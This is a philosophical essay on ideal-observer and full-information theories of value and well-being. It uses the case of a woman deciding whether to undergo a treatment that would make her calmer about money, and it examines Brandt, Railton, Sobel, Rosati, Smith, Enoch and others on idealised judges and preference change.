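- The conditions are rationally privileged in themselves. But favouring an end in those conditions is also something that a person can do, so there would be a fact about which ways of responding are rational that didn't depend on anyone's response. The theorist wanted to avoid facts of that kind.
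- The conditions are privileged because people would favour them from some further set of conditions. Then we need to know what makes the further conditions privileged, and so on without end.

It doesn't help if people in those conditions would favour judging in that way. If we aren't sure whether to trust the responses of fully informed people, hearing that fully informed people trust them will hardly reassure us.

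Lillehammer explains why colour doesn't raise the same problem. We can choose the standard conditions for seeing colour to suit our purposes. For example, we prefer normal eyesight to that of a few people with exceptionally acute perception because we want words that most people can use. But if we choose the conditions for judging reasons to suit our purposes, we have already assumed that those purposes are worth pursuing, which is what we were supposed to use the conditions to find out.

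A follower of Hume could refuse to begin the regress by saying that our responses give us reasons without needing any privilege of their own, just as a king can create knights without being one. Lillehammer rejects this because responses in any other conditions would then have an equal claim to give us reasons. I think he is right that the theorist has to say why sober reflection counts for more than drunkenness, though perhaps "because these are the conditions we trust" is a less bad answer than he suggests. Lewis would say something close to this, and he acknowledged its weakness, which is that a population with different dispositions could say the same.

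The difficulty affects Johnston and Smith differently. Johnston can treat his formula as linking value and reason without explaining reason in simpler terms. He then avoids the regress, but he can no longer claim that value requires nothing beyond facts about people's psychology. Smith's principle of limited altruism seems to fall under the first of the three explanations, the one Socrates pressed on Euthyphro. If relieving pain is desirable whether or not anyone desires it, then people who reason well desire it because it is desirable, and their desire is only a sign that it is.

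### Reasons to approve of a change

Even without a complete theory of reasons, we need to ask whether there is reason to approve of Ana's treatment, as well as whether she will approve of it, because her fear beforehand and her gladness afterwards might both be unsupported by reasons.

The reasons have to be of the right kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, a reward for desiring something may be a reason to desire it, but does not show that the thing is desirable. Suppose patients who are glad about their treatment recover faster. Ana then has a reason to become glad, and perhaps to avoid dwelling on what she has lost, but that reason has no bearing on whether the treatment was a good idea.

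She also cannot dismiss her later approval just because the treatment caused it. Her earlier caution had causes too, and a treatment that removes panic might help her weigh the risks properly. She should look at the considerations themselves, such as how likely a bad year is, what the savings would pay for, and how her anxiety burdens her family. If she can later explain why these supported a calmer attitude, her approval has some support beyond the fact that she has it. Saying only that money no longer bothers her would explain her approval but not justify it.

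But the treatment may also affect which considerations seem important to her. She might then explain fluently why security matters less than she used to think, and find her explanation entirely convincing, while her husband, who has heard the same facts, still thinks she was right the first time.

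## The agent's own better-informed self as judge

Ana's husband and her later self have heard the same facts and still disagree about how much security matters. He may be asking how much anyone in her position has reason to value it, while she may be asking only what is good for her. Several philosophers think the right judge of what is good for a person is that person herself, provided she knows enough.

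An agent's present desires can't settle what is good for her, because they may rest on ignorance. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, although he would love it. Sobel (2009) uses these examples in *Subjectivism and Idealization* to introduce full information accounts, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew what her options were really like. He traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Roughly, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind such theories is that we should not evaluate a person's life by ends completely alien to her own.

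### Brandt's test for desires

Richard Brandt, one of Firth's first critics, worked out a detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed reforming our language by replacing "good" with "rationally desired". He called a desire rational if it would survive what he named cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that this name is misleading, because Brandt kept only those parts of therapy in which a person faces facts and logic.

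The test has three steps:

1. Find something the person wants for its own sake, which she would still want if she put its consequences out of her mind.
2. Have her bring the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times.
3. If the desire would not survive this, it is irrational. All other desires are rational.

Nobody may use rewards, evaluative language or personal prestige to aid the process, and the agent may not use artificially induced states such as relaxation. Brandt wanted to prevent anyone's values from influencing the result in these ways.

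He expected four kinds of desire to fail: those that depend on false beliefs, those that come from artificial pressure by parents or the surrounding culture, those generalised from untypical cases, and those exaggerated by an early deprivation. Ana's concern for money could be of the last kind if her parents sometimes couldn't pay the rent. If she often reminded herself, in detail, how different her circumstances are now, her concern might shrink to fit the risks she actually runs. It might also grow, if remembering the bad years made her prouder of having escaped them.

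Ana's treatment makes her calm without telling her anything, so it is not a test of this kind. If her concern fades during the treatment, Brandt would not take that as evidence that the concern was irrational. He would ask whether it would also have faded if she had only thought about the facts.

Brandt acknowledged that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that no amount of reflection removes them, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that the definition also makes an alcoholic's desire to drink rational if it persists after he has lost his job and family and understands exactly why. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that reflection doesn't affect, which would be neither rational nor irrational. Desires that reflection would remove would be irrational, and those it would create or strengthen would be rational.

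Brandt could reply that the alcoholic's desires for his job and family also survive the test, so the craving is only one of several rational desires. But if the craving is the strongest of them, the test gives us no reason to call it the wrong one to satisfy.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected to the second step on the grounds that there is no single way to represent the facts vividly. Suppose Ana has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing her income. She can picture one winter without money for a doctor, or nineteen ordinary winters in which she worried for nothing. Both pictures are accurate, but the first may strengthen her desire to save and the second may weaken it. So the facts alone don't determine whether the desire would survive.

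A defender could require her to picture all twenty winters, each for the same length of time. This rule is fair and doesn't rely on any view about what is valuable, but it leaves open whether she should imagine the bad winter as a film or as a page in an account book, and the two could easily affect her differently. The best remaining reply is probably that a desire has no definite status if it comes and goes with the style of presentation. This is tolerable if such desires are rare, but nobody has shown that they are.

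### Railton and the thirsty traveller

A more basic problem with asking what a person would want if she knew everything is that she might want things suited only to someone who knows everything. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. We can learn very little about what would be a good life for the labourer from the informed self's desire to work on a hard problem.

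Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by asking the informed self a different question. He calls the actual person A and the informed self A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and no errors in reasoning about means and ends. Something is good for A if it satisfies what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

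In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is also dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Clear liquids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness, but Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them.

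We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, not what he would like to drink himself. He would want to want clear liquids, or at least to act as though he wanted them. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he has no desire for them.

The two levels let the theory combine Lonnie-Plus's knowledge with the needs of Lonnie, who has the upset stomach, the tastes and the homesickness. The labourer's informed self can enjoy mathematics without wanting the labourer to take it up. A fully informed self needs no more information, but he can want his less informed self to seek some. The two levels also help with Sennett's alcoholic. Even if full information left his craving intact, his informed self could want his actual self not to have it, and the craving would then not be part of his good.

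Lewis also used a desire about a desire, but to define what is a value for "us". Railton defines what is good for one person, and he assumes that it varies with people's constitutions and circumstances. He accepts that some people may be made in a way that requires "not-very-appetizing things" for them to flourish. If cruelty is part of someone's good, Railton would rather criticise it as morally bad than deny that it could be good for that person.

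Railton also has an unusual answer to the question Socrates put to Euthyphro. Facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear liquids good for him, and these facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he wants. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. If an event has an objective probability of one-fifth, a perfectly informed physicist would be one-fifth confident that it will happen. The probability explains her confidence, not the reverse. Railton also thinks that a person's good can explain what happens to him. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants were closer to his interests.

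But on Railton's account, facts about dehydration count as facts about Lonnie's good only because an informed Lonnie would respond to them in a certain way. If Lonnie were constituted so that his informed self wanted him to stay thirsty, the same kind of facts would support the opposite conclusion. The theory therefore still relies on a response, much as Pettit's account of "red" does.

A person's beliefs about her good usually affect what she wants. Someone who desires a thing but wonders whether it is good for her may suspect that she knows too little, or that she is captivated by one attractive feature. That worry should ease if she learns that her informed self would want her to want it, and grow if she learns the reverse. Railton allows that this may be a psychological regularity rather than a requirement of reason, so his link between value and motive is weaker than the one Michael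 Smith wanted.

### What the informed self wants for us

Shemmer points out that Lonnie-Plus's knowledge and his skill with means and ends don't guarantee that he wishes Lonnie well. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't show that cleaning the path is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would conclude that he had a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer. We can't repair the theory by requiring the informed self to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what we were trying to define.

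Railton's wording contains a partial answer. Lonnie-Plus has to consider what he would want if he were in Lonnie's position, so ordinary prudence can take the place of benevolence. If he expected to have the upset stomach himself, he would be unlikely to recommend milk out of spite. But prudence doesn't solve the whole problem, because Lonnie-Plus may have acquired new ideas about what is worth having.

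Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require, and who then wants his actual self to convert too. From the actual person's point of view, it would be unreasonable to convert merely because the convert recommends it. Shemmer therefore proposes that the informed self may give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. The actual person need not understand the justification, but someone they reasonably trust must be able to.

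This restriction is useful when the advice concerns a change of values, since people whose values have changed usually approve of the change. Its drawback is that some good things are hard to justify to anyone who hasn't experienced them. A man who dislikes children may be unable to see, even with a trusted friend's help, why he would be glad to be a father. Shemmer concludes that the most defensible reading of Railton's theory doesn't match our intuitive idea of a person's good.

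### Whether one mind can know many lives

Full information about Ana's options includes what it would be like to live them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach unworkable. Some experiences seem to teach us things that no description can. If so, Ana's informed self would need to have the experiences rather than just read about them, and Sobel considers two ways she might.

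The better-informed self might live the lives one after another, but each life would change how she experiences the next. Someone who has already lived in Cairo and Tokyo can move to a small village, but she can't find out what life there is like for a woman who has never lived anywhere else or thought of leaving. Living the lives in a different order would distort them in a different way.

Or she might forget each life before she begins the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Amnesia prevents the lives from affecting one another while she lives them, but it doesn't tell us how to judge them afterwards. When the memories return, she remembers both the contentment of the village and the excitement of Tokyo, and she no longer has the viewpoint of either the villager or the traveller. If we instead collect the verdict she gave during each life, the verdicts may conflict. Ana might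 rank calm first in the calm life and security first in the careful one. We would then need a rule for combining the verdicts, and she can't supply it without taking up one of the viewpoints again.

Some defenders question how much experience the judge needs. In his 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa says he has trouble seeing how knowledge of what something is like is evaluative in any important way. He thinks an informed self could assess a life accurately from true statements about it. This seems right for Lonnie, who needs facts about digestion, but less convincing for Ana, who has to compare two states of mind and has had little practice with one of them.

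A more modest reply is that the theory needn't rank every possible life. People mostly choose between a few options, and an informed self could compare these two at a time. Where her preference remained unsettled, we could say that neither option is better. Railton already allows for such ties, which he thinks would make a person's good "just pluralistic". The word "bald" is useful even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and "good for Ana" could also be useful despite having unclear cases.

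Railton also suggests that we can approach full information in small steps. We are fairly confident about how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned the consequences of drinking milk, and a long series of such changes might lead all the way to Lonnie-Plus. Railton says it is a big "if" whether the steps would lead to the same result in any order. Sobel's case of living the lives in sequence gives us reason to think that the order sometimes matters. The small-step method works best when learning one thing doesn't change how the person responds to the next. With ice cream, as Sobel notes in his later paper, we can cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order, but there is no obvious way to do this between lives.

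Don Loeb's "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995) largely agrees with Sobel but puts more weight on practical facts about human beings. Acquiring all this knowledge would take many lifetimes. Defenders answer that the informed self is only an ideal, so it doesn't matter that nobody could become her. Loeb replies that the ideal may conflict with the laws of human psychology. If so, we have no good way of saying what Ana would want if she were fully informed, since everything we know about her desires comes from observing her as a human being. This objection seems too strong for small improvements in her knowledge, but it is fair against confident claims about what she would want if she knew everything.

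### A judge who looks down on the life she judges

Sobel's last worry is that the informed self might be so far above the actual self that she would regard the actual self's life as barely worth living. She has grown used to remarkable powers of mind and known the best that any life can offer. She might prefer death to returning to ordinary existence, as most of us would prefer it to severe brain damage. The theory would then imply that death is good for someone living a reasonably happy life.

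One answer is that Ana's better-informed self would be making a mistake. She dreads losing her abilities, but Ana has never had them and so can't miss them. A fully informed judge knows this, and Railton asks what she would want in Ana's actual condition. If she can't stop comparing that condition with her own, she has failed to put herself in Ana's place.

Another answer is that the informed self needn't react like an ordinary person who has had a shock, since we can stipulate that she isn't prone to despair or contempt. But the theory gets its authority from the judge being Ana with better information, and every trait we add or remove to get a sensible verdict makes her less like Ana. The first answer is better because it removes a mistake without changing her temperament.

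### Whether the judge is still Ana

Connie Rosati developed this concern in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, distinguishes two arguments in it.

The first begins from the idea that a person's good must connect with something she cares about. Her informed self may need emotional capacities that she lacks in order to understand all her options. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to empathize with them to grasp how much this hurts them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, her informed self's wishes may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

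Rosati's second argument is that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't require a different personality for each flavour, but it takes one sort of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others and another to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be, in Norlin's phrase, "psychologically so chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin is not persuaded that such a person is impossible, and thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems.

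Rosati is cautious about whether the actual person could dismiss the adviser as "not really her". According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks the two needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense. We can give the informed self's reactions authority if her position addresses the concerns that made us look for a better point of view. A woman who wonders whether she is hurting her friends has a reason to listen to someone who can tell, even someone more empathetic than she is. She would have less reason to listen if she had never wondered. Rosati adds the difficulty that so large a change in personality might introduce traits we would find repugnant.

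Sarch (2010) rejects the first argument's starting point, that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five of Rosati's arguments for this view and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, what the adviser says about the woman without empathy could be true even if it never moves her. That protects the theory but gives up some of the appeal of relying on the agent's own verdict.

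Beaulieu (1997) keeps closer to the agent's concerns. Rosati complained that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The blunt woman may have little empathy but still want to be a kinder friend. Her informed self can then appeal to something she already cares about when advising her to cultivate empathy. This works only for people who have such ideals, though perhaps most people do.

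Norlin suggests requiring less information. Rosati's arguments target a judge who knows everything about her options, and they have much less force against one who knows everything she is capable of knowing. Brandt's test is similarly modest, since it uses only available information. But Loeb objects that this ties a person's good to the science of her day. In 1840 doctors did not know that drinking water could spread cholera, so the test might imply that drinking from a contaminated pump was good for a thirsty Londoner, which is plainly false. A sensible compromise is to include any fact about the options, no matter who discovers it, but leave out experiences that would turn the agent into someone else. This rule handles the pump case, but it is harder to apply when the option is a new set of feelings.

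### Ana-Plus on the treatment

Unlike Firth's impartial observer, Ana-Plus starts from Ana's own desires, including her attachment to her family and her wish for better nights. Ana-Plus also knows how likely a bad year is, how the treatment works, and how Ana would feel about the savings afterwards. If Ana-Plus would want Ana to want the treatment, Ana can regard this as the opinion she would have reached herself with more time and better evidence. Ana can also check parts of it by learning some of the facts and seeing whether her attitude changes.

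The verdict concerns only what is good for Ana. Sobel mentions that full information accounts have traditionally excluded some of a person's informed desires as irrelevant to her own good. Otherwise, nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own good for others. Ana-Plus might think the treatment would make Ana's own life better and still want her to refuse it for the sake of her children.

The verdict also depends on whether the informed self is constructed from the agent before or after the change. Railton ties what is good for someone at a given time to the facts about her at that time, and says that changes in a person's interests raise issues he can't pursue in the paper. Ana's unease whenever the savings run low is among the relevant facts before the treatment but not afterwards. An informed self constructed from the earlier Ana could therefore want her to value security, while one constructed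 from the later Ana could want her to stay calm, and neither need be mistaken about the facts.

Even the first of these judges is no longer quite Ana. To compare the two lives properly, she needs to know what it is like to have a quiet evening without thinking about money. Hundreds of such evenings, real or very vividly imagined, could teach her this, but they may also weaken her fear and perhaps her attachment to the savings, much as the treatment would. Railton warns that giving people the information we want them to judge by can disturb the desires we are trying to measure. If Ana-Plus then recommends the treatment, she may have learned something about calm that Ana doesn't know, or she may just care less about security.

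## How imagining an ideal judge can alter the judge

Learning about calm may change what Ana-Plus cares about, and the same problem can arise with other ideal judges. Each theory so far defines value, or a person's good, by what someone would approve of under different conditions, and creating those conditions may change the attitude we wanted to consult.

### When the test destroys what it tests for

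Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. He has a good reason to find out what is in the glass. But suppose we say that a person has a reason to do something if and only if she would be motivated to do it if she were fully informed and fully rational. If the man were fully informed, he would already know about the petrol and have no wish to find out, so this definition implies that he has no reason to find out.

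Robertson (2003) calls the definition "naïve subjectivism" in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*. The definition commits the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope identified in many areas of philosophy in 1978. A theory commits this fallacy when it analyses a fact using a conditional, and making the "if" clause true would change that fact. Robert Johnson attributed the fallacy in 1999 to overlooked "dependencies" between the fact and the two halves of the conditional (quoted in Hyun 2015, *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*).

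The problem arises whenever people's imperfections give them reasons. A forgetful man has a reason to write a shopping list, and a hot-tempered man has a reason to count to ten, but their ideal selves would not need to. People often want to change their values to correct an imperfection, so the fallacy is a particular danger for anyone judging modifications.

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis describes a similar case, in which a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and has resolved that if anyone ever strikes it, he will cast a spell to toughen it before it can break. Until then he does nothing to it. The glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, so Lewis counts it as fragile, although it would not break if struck. He calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test. The lack of a disposition can be finkish too. A tough glass might become fragile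 when struck, and then break.

A judge's attitudes could be finkish in both ways, since imagining something could remove a disposition or create one. Suppose a certain grief is so terrible that anyone who imagined it fully would go numb and stop wanting to avoid anything. A simple conditional would imply that we are not disposed to want to avoid this grief. Or suppose Ana doesn't now value calm more than security, but would come to do so while imagining hundreds of quiet evenings. The conditional would imply that she already has a disposition that the imagining would create.

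Lewis solves this by looking for a "causal basis", a property of the glass that would join with the blow to cause the breaking. The sorcerer's glass is fragile because it has such a property and would break if it kept that property long enough after the blow. The tough glass doesn't have the property until someone strikes it, so it isn't fragile.

This helps with the grief, because we already have whatever makes us recoil from lesser griefs, and if we kept it while imagining the terrible one, we would recoil from that too. Lewis says much the same about "killer yellow", a colour imagined by Saul Kripke that instantly kills anyone who sees it. He doesn't think it refutes a dispositional theory of colour, because a thing can be disposed to affect us in a certain way provided that seeing it doesn't alter us first.

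The solution is harder to apply to Ana, because we don't know what property to look for. Someone who would love pineapple at the first bite presumably already has the basis for liking it. Many people dislike coffee at first, and drinking it seems to produce the taste for it. Ana's preference for calm could be of either kind. She must already have some property that enables her to acquire the preference, but a tough glass that a blow would make fragile also has a property that enables it to become fragile, even though it isn't fragile yet.

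Lewis's solution doesn't help the man with the petrol. A glass could keep its structure when struck, even if a watching sorcerer makes that unlikely. But the man's reason to inquire depends on his ignorance, and he can't remain ignorant while fully informed.

### Asking the ideal self for advice

Michael Smith's solution does work for the man with the petrol. It resembles Railton's use of two levels. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) explains it with an example that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A woman loses badly at squash and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent with the racquet. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the angry player tried to do that, she could not stop herself from hitting her opponent.

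Smith concludes that we should treat the rational self as an adviser, not as an example to copy. The angry player's rational self, taking her anger into account, would want her to leave the court and calm down. Similarly, the thirsty man's informed self can want him to check the glass.

The fallacy can return if the adviser has to talk to the agent. Kate Manne proposed that a person has a reason to do something only if she would have some motive to do it after a wise and well-informed adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun replies with the case of Ms. Introvert, who is lonely after a long time alone but finds all conversation exhausting. She has an excellent reason to call an old friend, but after talking to the adviser she would want no more company for weeks. Manne can handle the petrol case with a short conversation, in which the adviser only tells the man that the glass doesn't contain what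 he thinks and recommends that he look into it. But even a conversation that short would exhaust Ms. Introvert.

An imaginary adviser avoids this problem, but we still have to decide which parts of the agent's psychology she should take as given. She has to plan around the squash player's anger without sharing it. Smith says that a preference for beer over wine is among the circumstances an adviser should consider, but according to Tubert, he doesn't explain how to tell which other attitudes count as circumstances.

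Tubert suggests that the adviser should accept a desire if it doesn't rest on further desires. The thirsty man wants to drink from this glass because he wants gin and thinks the glass contains it, so the adviser can correct that desire. His desire for gin rests on no other desire, so she accepts it and works out how he can satisfy it. This is sensible in the case of gin, but it protects basic desires from much criticism. If a man's contempt for foreigners doesn't rest on any other desire, the adviser has to accept that too. She can tell him that it conflicts with other things he wants, but she can't ask whether he would be better off with different basic desires, which is often what we want to know about a modification.

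Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, also objects that a theory connecting reasons with advice no longer connects them with motives. Wanting someone else to leave the court is not a motive to leave it oneself. He thinks the older model, which asks what we would be motivated to do if we were rational, can accommodate Smith's cases. Tubert answers that her adviser begins with the agent's own basic desires and considers what the agent is capable of doing, so the motive is in some sense already present, even if the agent doesn't see what it supports.

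Some reasons disappear once a person has the experience they concern. In an earlier paper that Robertson discusses, Sobel imagined a food that people are glad to have tasted but never want to taste again. Someone who has never tried it has a reason to taste it, but his fully experienced adviser does not. Sobel called such reasons "fragile" and thought they refuted Williams's view that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. Robertson replies that someone could hear about the food and try it because he had never tasted anything like it. This seems right, and it means that a person can sometimes see the point of an experience before having it. Robertson recalls Harry Frankfurt suggesting that perhaps only someone who has raised a child can see the value of doing so. She sympathises but thinks this isn't, strictly speaking, true.

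Eric Wiland's *Good advice and rational action* (2000) raises the more practical difficulty that nobody has access to what her fully rational self would advise. In practice, we take advice only from other people.

Even if Ana could hear her adviser, the adviser's attitudes would still result from the idealisation. Smith changed the question we ask about the ideal self, but not the process of idealising her. If imagining hundreds of evenings has made Ana-Plus care less about savings, that will affect what she wants for Ana as much as what she wants for herself.

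### The order of learning

To construct the adviser, we also have to choose the order in which she learns things, and her values may depend on that order. Her beliefs need not, since someone who updates her probabilities by the standard rule will reach the same result whichever of two pieces of evidence she learns first.

Suppose we could measure Ana's concern for security, and it is now 40 points. Vividly imagining her family's ruin would add 30 points, and a calm month would halve whatever concern she had at the time.

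| Order | Start | After the first experience | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin, then calm | 40 | 70 | 35 |
| Calm, then ruin | 40 | 20 | 50 |

She has the same two experiences in either order but ends up with different values. We could take the average, 42.5, but that would mean choosing to give the two orders equal weight. If there were a correct level of concern to discover, we could prefer the order that more reliably led to it. We can't appeal to that reason if the judge's response is what makes the level correct.

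The other conditions that theorists impose on ideal judges raise the same problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, discuss it for software that changes what people like by recommending songs or videos. Many writers hold that serving a person's interests means respecting the preferences she would have with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that these requirements are "meta-preferences", or preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and would not want a calm, detached version of themselves to make their decisions.

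We can't tell which preferences are a person's true ones just by watching what she does. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that we can't infer from a person's behaviour both what she prefers and how rational she is unless we make normative assumptions. When Ana turns down a holiday to save money, she may want security and be pursuing it sensibly, or she may want the holiday and be too anxious to take it.

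Perhaps Ana's own meta-preferences should decide how we idealise her. She might also have what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences, which concern how her preferences are formed. For example, she might be happy to become calmer by talking to friends, but not through subliminal messages. The standard would then still be her own, but she may have no settled view about such things, or a bad one. The man who despises foreigners, for instance, may trust only his father's newspaper and refuse to meet them.

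It is also unclear why Ana's attitudes to procedures should take such priority over everything else she cares about. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ana liked the sound of a procedure but then learned that it would make her stop loving her children, she would probably reject it.

We could instead ask which procedure she would choose if she were better informed and had reflected well. But we would need a procedure for deciding what counts as reflecting well. It isn't enough that the person a procedure produces approves of it, because too many procedures would pass that test. Someone who has spent a year in a strict religious community may recommend it to everyone, but she might have recommended arguing with sceptics if she had spent the year doing that.

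Lillehammer's regress arises from the same demand for a standard by which to judge the standard. Ben-Moshe's modest observer suggests an answer. People construct this observer's position from their existing practice of judging one another, so they don't have to justify a standard before they begin. They can use some of their judgements to correct other judgements, for instance when they notice they have left out someone's interests.

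This is roughly how people revise their values, and there may be no better way. But the result can still depend on where they start. Ana could begin with the views of her mother's friends, who lived through bad years, or with those of her own friends, who didn't. Even if she corrected each group's mistakes with equal care, her views about saving could depend on which group she started with.

Order and starting point matter less when every reasonable procedure gives the same answer. It is hard to think of a reasonable procedure that would lead Ana to want her children to go hungry. But the treatment raises the question of how much weight security should have, and a few more quiet evenings or stories about bad years could change the answer.

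### Enoch's question

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks why anyone who thinks our responses make things good should want to improve those responses. Sobel quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. We change the battery because we want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason, because whatever it showed would be correct. Similarly, wanting a judge to be calm and well informed is natural if she is detecting what is good, but dispositional theories deny that she is.

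One answer is that idealising gives more plausible results, since people sometimes want to drink petrol they have mistaken for something else, or to marry the wrong person. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks that idealising merely to get the right results is ad hoc and that a theory needs a further rationale. Lewis gave another answer, that we already try to imagine things more fully when we are unsure of their value. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps falsely, that values exist independently of us and that imagining things helps us to track them.

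He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary concept of value. They can keep the practice of imagining things fully and give up the assumption behind it. This is a large exception, since Sobel says defenders of idealisation have typically offered their theories in this spirit, citing Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton.

Sobel's main reply is that idealisation does help us detect what our options are really like. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, for example, wants the marriage as she imagines it. He argues that only a desire based on accurate information is really for the thing itself, and that this gives a subjectivist a reason to prefer informed desires without assuming anything is good independently of them. He also doubts that anyone idealises to get answers chosen in advance, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed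 person would want.

Enoch believes that subjectivists should start with actual desires, because they want to connect a person's good with the person as she is. Sobel answers that something needn't be alien to us just because we haven't discovered that we would like it. Parents tell children to try a new food because they might like it, and a tourist would be strange if he refused to ask local people about restaurants because their answers might give him new desires. Sobel adds that people are alienated from some of their actual desires, as Lewis's addict is from his craving, so counting every actual desire wouldn't guarantee that connection either.

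In a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again points out that these theorists rarely let all our actual responses count, and instead privilege some of them.

Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism does require us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. The general point is useful apart from his version of subjectivism. We might idealise someone to find out what she already cares about, as when we ask whether the thirsty man would still want this glass if he knew what was in it. Or we might do it to give her better concerns than she has now. A subjectivist can easily justify idealising to find out her existing concerns, since he wants to know what her attitudes are. To justify giving her new ones, he has to say what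 makes them better, and Enoch's question is still a good one there.

Sobel's reply is convincing when a person lacks facts about an option, but theorists have required more than knowledge of the facts. Firth's observer, for example, must be dispassionate, which a furious man is not, even if he knows exactly what revenge would be like. Sobel can drop such requirements, but he would then have to accept the furious man's desire for revenge as authoritative.

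His reply also helps Ana less than it helps the woman with the sweetheart. Ana already knows that the treatment would make her calm, that she would care less about her savings and that she would be glad. She doesn't know how this would feel, and she may be unable to find out without starting to care less. Sobel gives authority to desires that accurate information creates as well as those that survive it. If learning what calm is like makes Ana want it more than security, he counts her new desire as really being for calm. She might accept that and still wonder whether she has discovered something about calm or has just become a different judge of it.

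### Judging one change by another

An idealisation that alters a person's desires or values is itself a modification of her. Nobody carries it out, but its authority comes from the changes it would make. When Ana consults Ana-Plus about the treatment, she is using one imagined change in herself to judge another, so Ana-Plus can't be a neutral judge.

Ana could avoid this if her values were separate from the rest of her mind, like instructions in a sealed envelope. We could then give her any amount of information and experience without changing them. But we could also read the instructions to learn what she valued, and would need an ideal judge only to tell her how to get it. Real people's values are mixed up with their beliefs, moods and habits, which is partly why philosophers turned to ideal judges.

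Some idealisations change very little. Telling the thirsty man that the glass contains petrol removes his desire to drink from it but not his desire for gin, so he can accept the correction by his present standards. Ana could likewise accept the news that her bank insures her savings, even if it made her worry less. Hundreds of quiet evenings, though, might change how much she cares about security for its own sake. She may still trust those evenings more than the treatment, perhaps because she would be awake and thinking throughout. That preference seems sensible, but it is Ana's present one, and Ana-Plus can't independently confirm it because the evenings would have shaped her too.

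## Approval before the change as a test

Ana must decide about the treatment while she still has her present values, and the doctor offering it must decide whether her answer is enough. Four tests can apply to a modification, and they differ in whose approval they require and when.

1. *Prior approval.* Ana, as she is today, favours the modification.
2. *Informed prior approval.* She would favour it if she had full information and reasoned without error, with her values not yet altered by the modification.
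3. *Later approval.* She will be glad afterwards that she had it.
4. *Impartial approval.* An ideal observer with no stake in the matter would approve of it.

We can apply the first test by asking her. We can apply the third by waiting, or by talking to people who have already had the treatment. The second and fourth concern what someone would think in conditions that will probably never come about, so we can only estimate the answers.

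### Result, process and permission

Ana may want to be a calmer person but hate the idea of taking a pill to become one. Franklin and colleagues support taking such preferences about process seriously. They cite Colburn's argument that subliminal influence is wrong because a person who doesn't know about it can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. On this account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. Ana's pill seems acceptable too, if she knows what it does. They also cite Cass Sunstein's standard that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The pill doesn't engage that capacity, though Ana's decision to take it can.

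Someone can also approve of the process but not the result. A devout student may think that open argument is the right way to form beliefs, choose her university for that reason, and be appalled to learn that she will lose her faith there. If we ask whether she approves of the change, her answer will depend on whether she thinks we mean the arguments or the loss of faith.

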